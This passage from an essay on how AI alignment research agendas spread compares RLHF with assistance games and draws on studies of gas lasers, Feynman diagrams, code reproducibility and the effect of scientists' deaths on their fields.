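RLHF and assistance games both start from the problem that a machine does not know what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published their paper on assistance games in 2016, a year before the human-feedback paper. Interest in the problem can't explain why companies adopted RLHF and not assistance games.

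This pair is less closely matched than debate and amplification. The founders were different people, one team worked mostly in companies and the other at a university, and RLHF research had far more computing power by 2020. But chatbot revenue can't explain the original difference, because OpenAI was already training language models on human feedback three years before ChatGPT.

RLHF was also much less technically demanding than assistance games. It is in effect their easiest special case, and it avoids the planning and most of the modelling of human behaviour that the full framework needs.

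AI companies had hired people from Russell's centre at Berkeley, so this difficulty is a better explanation than ignorance. It may not have been decisive, because a company that expected large profits from assistance games might have paid to overcome it.

### When papers were not enough

Historians and sociologists of science have studied how methods spread in cases that are better documented than alignment research. In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories with working lasers had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved. Four of the 12 links through which the knowledge passed involved people moving long-term.

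The main obstacle was that even the laser's inventors did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and found this impossible. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Some scientists also deliberately left details out of their articles to stay ahead of competitors. Money was a smaller obstacle, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000.

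Personal teaching also helped spread a technique in theoretical physics, where calculations need no equipment. Kaiser (2005), in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, traced how physicists learned to use the line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948 to organise long calculations. Feynman's first audience could not follow him. Freeman Dyson, a younger colleague, worked out explicit rules for the diagrams and taught them to other young physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students.

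Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. More than four-fifths of the articles came from the Princeton researchers or people they had trained. Departments that had no contact with this network did not use the diagrams, even years after Dyson published his instructions. At the University of Pennsylvania, one student was told to choose another topic or leave, because nobody there could teach the method.

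Ambitious young theorists may have been more likely both to go to Princeton and to try new methods, so the journal counts alone don't prove that teaching caused the spread. The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because the Cold War cut personal contact with American physicists for reasons unrelated to the diagrams' usefulness, though it restricted more than personal contact. Soviet physicists began using the diagrams at a pace similar to other countries' only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

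Neel Nanda's role in interpretability resembles Dyson's role in spreading Feynman diagrams, since both explained methods that others had introduced and trained people who took those methods elsewhere. A method can lose its original purpose even when it spreads through close personal teaching, as the diagrams did. Fewer than a fifth of the articles used them for the kind of calculation they were designed to do, and more than half applied them to nuclear physics, where Feynman warned that the results were unreliable.

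### What changes when code is public

Machine-learning researchers can share code, data and trained models, which together are closer to the working laser. For *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of how well AI agents reproduce research, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 687 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. About 77% of the papers came with code, and 33% came with code, data and trained models.

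A written description is often enough to reimplement a machine learning method, even without code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeding with 162, or 64%. That is far better than Collins's laser builders managed from written sources, though Raff chose papers that interested him, and some of the methods were well known enough to appear in lecture notes.

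Raff's results also suggest that contact with authors still matters when a reader gets stuck:

| Contact with authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff did not contact them | 205 | 139 (68%) |
| They replied to his questions | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| They did not reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |

The gap between 85% and 4% is too large for the replies alone to explain. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff thought a reply might have motivated him to keep trying. Still, most successes needed no contact, an important difference from Collins's lasers.

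Raff was more likely to reproduce papers that specified their settings, had more tables and had fewer equations per page, which fits the idea that legibility helps. He also reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once before writing the code. This result is partly circular, because a method that is easy to implement will also need fewer readings. Raff did all the work himself, and someone with more mathematical training might have had less trouble with the equations. That matters for infra-Bayesianism, whose natural audience is mathematicians.

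Public code does not remove the need for skill. In the *RECLAIM* tests, the best agent reproduced only 41% of the papers that came with everything, 27% of those without trained models and 15% of those without code. The three groups contained different papers, so the missing material may not explain the whole decline, and Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest current models.

Agents may soon make this kind of skill less scarce. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a later classification by Collins to design an agent that recovers unwritten knowledge. The agent reads the code of related papers to find details that readers were assumed to know, runs its own code to learn from the errors, and looks for habits shared across many papers. On 40 recent papers, its results were on average within about 10% of those from the official code. *Coding-agents can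 replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) provides instructions that let ordinary coding agents attempt the same task. Results across other sciences are more mixed. In *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the best of ten frontier agent set-ups fully reproduced 14% of 93 tasks, though it earned 59% of the available partial credit.

Collins's and Kaiser's findings therefore apply better to some alignment agendas than to others. Students could train a small sparse autoencoder using a published formula and public code, without visiting the method's inventors. Large-scale RLHF was more like the laser, because success depended on the instructions given to labellers and on training that was unstable and hard for outsiders to repeat. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster. Infra-Bayesianism resembles Feynman's diagrams before Dyson, since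 its rules are in print but newcomers have few people to learn them from. Nanda considers his main contribution as a mentor to be teaching students to judge what to work on and when to stop, a skill they can't learn from a code library.

### What happens when a leading scientist is gone

Collins and Kaiser described how methods spread but could not test what would change without a founder. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) came closer to such a test in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

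The comparison matters because publication in most of these subfields was already declining. Suppose outsiders' annual output falls from 100 papers to 80 in the comparison subfields, but only to 87 in those that lost a leading scientist. The estimated effect is then an increase of about 9%, the difference between 80 and 87, even though output fell in both groups.

After a scientist died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase was about 38% among papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations. Most of the new contributors had done little or no work in the subfield before. Very few of the dead scientists had controlled grants or journals, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

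Unlike the life-science subfields, iterated amplification and attainable utility preservation did not open up after their founders, Christiano and Turner, moved on. The subfields were in a much stronger position because many outsiders already worked in them. Before the scientist's death, former co-authors had written only about 11% of a subfield's papers. By contrast, a young agenda may lose most of its researchers when its founder leaves.

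The newcomers in the life sciences also drew mainly on research from outside the subfield, and less on the dead scientist's work, so they revived the topic but did not necessarily continue the founder's programme. Activation engineering, which kept growing without Turner and Pope, is a closer match.

Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as those with very small teams or a few huge projects, and alignment has both. Their study is strong evidence that a founder's presence can discourage outsiders in an established field, but it only weakly supports the idea that founders should leave a new one.

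### Do good ideas spread by themselves?

Several leading laboratories adopted sparse autoencoders before the main tests against simpler methods appeared in 2025, so they can't have done so because the method's usefulness had been demonstrated. This is hard to explain on the simplest version of the merit explanation, in which researchers adopt methods that work and ignore those that don't.

Researchers can fairly be described as responding to early results that looked promising at the time. But if promise counts as merit, merit can explain almost any adoption, because people rarely take up a method they consider hopeless. Testing this explanation would require recording experts' expectations for several methods in advance and checking whether the ones they rated most promising spread fastest.

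Merit better explains the later retreat from sparse autoencoders, since DeepMind's interpretability team gave them lower priority after its own test went badly. Yet many researchers kept working with them, partly because they remained useful for exploration and perhaps partly because the tools and trained people were already available.

Debate also fits the simple version poorly, because it spread despite two early null results. Attainable utility preservation, by contrast, reduced side effects in the environments where its founders tested it, but few outsiders continued the work. Poor results on language models can't explain that, because interest faded before anyone had seriously tried the method on them.

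### How far commercial value goes

Commercial value separates the two agendas that reached products from the other eight, as expected, because companies rarely put a method into a product unless the product benefits. It explains much less about which agendas spread as research, since mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders, debate and assistance games all attracted independent groups before they had an obvious commercial use.

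Interpretability is the strongest counterexample because of its size. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found more papers on interpretability than on alignment training at the three conferences it covered. The comparison understates commercial research, but it shows that a large research field can grow without a product to support it.

Anthropic and DeepMind paid for interpretability teams, and charities linked to effective altruism funded researchers outside companies. The companies may have expected the research to improve their products eventually, or wanted to attract staff who cared about safety. If so, commercial motives contributed indirectly, but they would not explain why philanthropic funders chose interpretability or why doctoral students wanted to study it.

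Debate had even less commercial support in its early years, when university researchers paid people to argue about short stories, work that no company needed. Independent groups had been running such experiments for four years when DeepMind tested debate as a training method in 2026.

A product was not enough to spread iterated amplification either. Ought's founders saw their product, Elicit, as a continuation of the idea, but customers could use it without learning anything about amplification.
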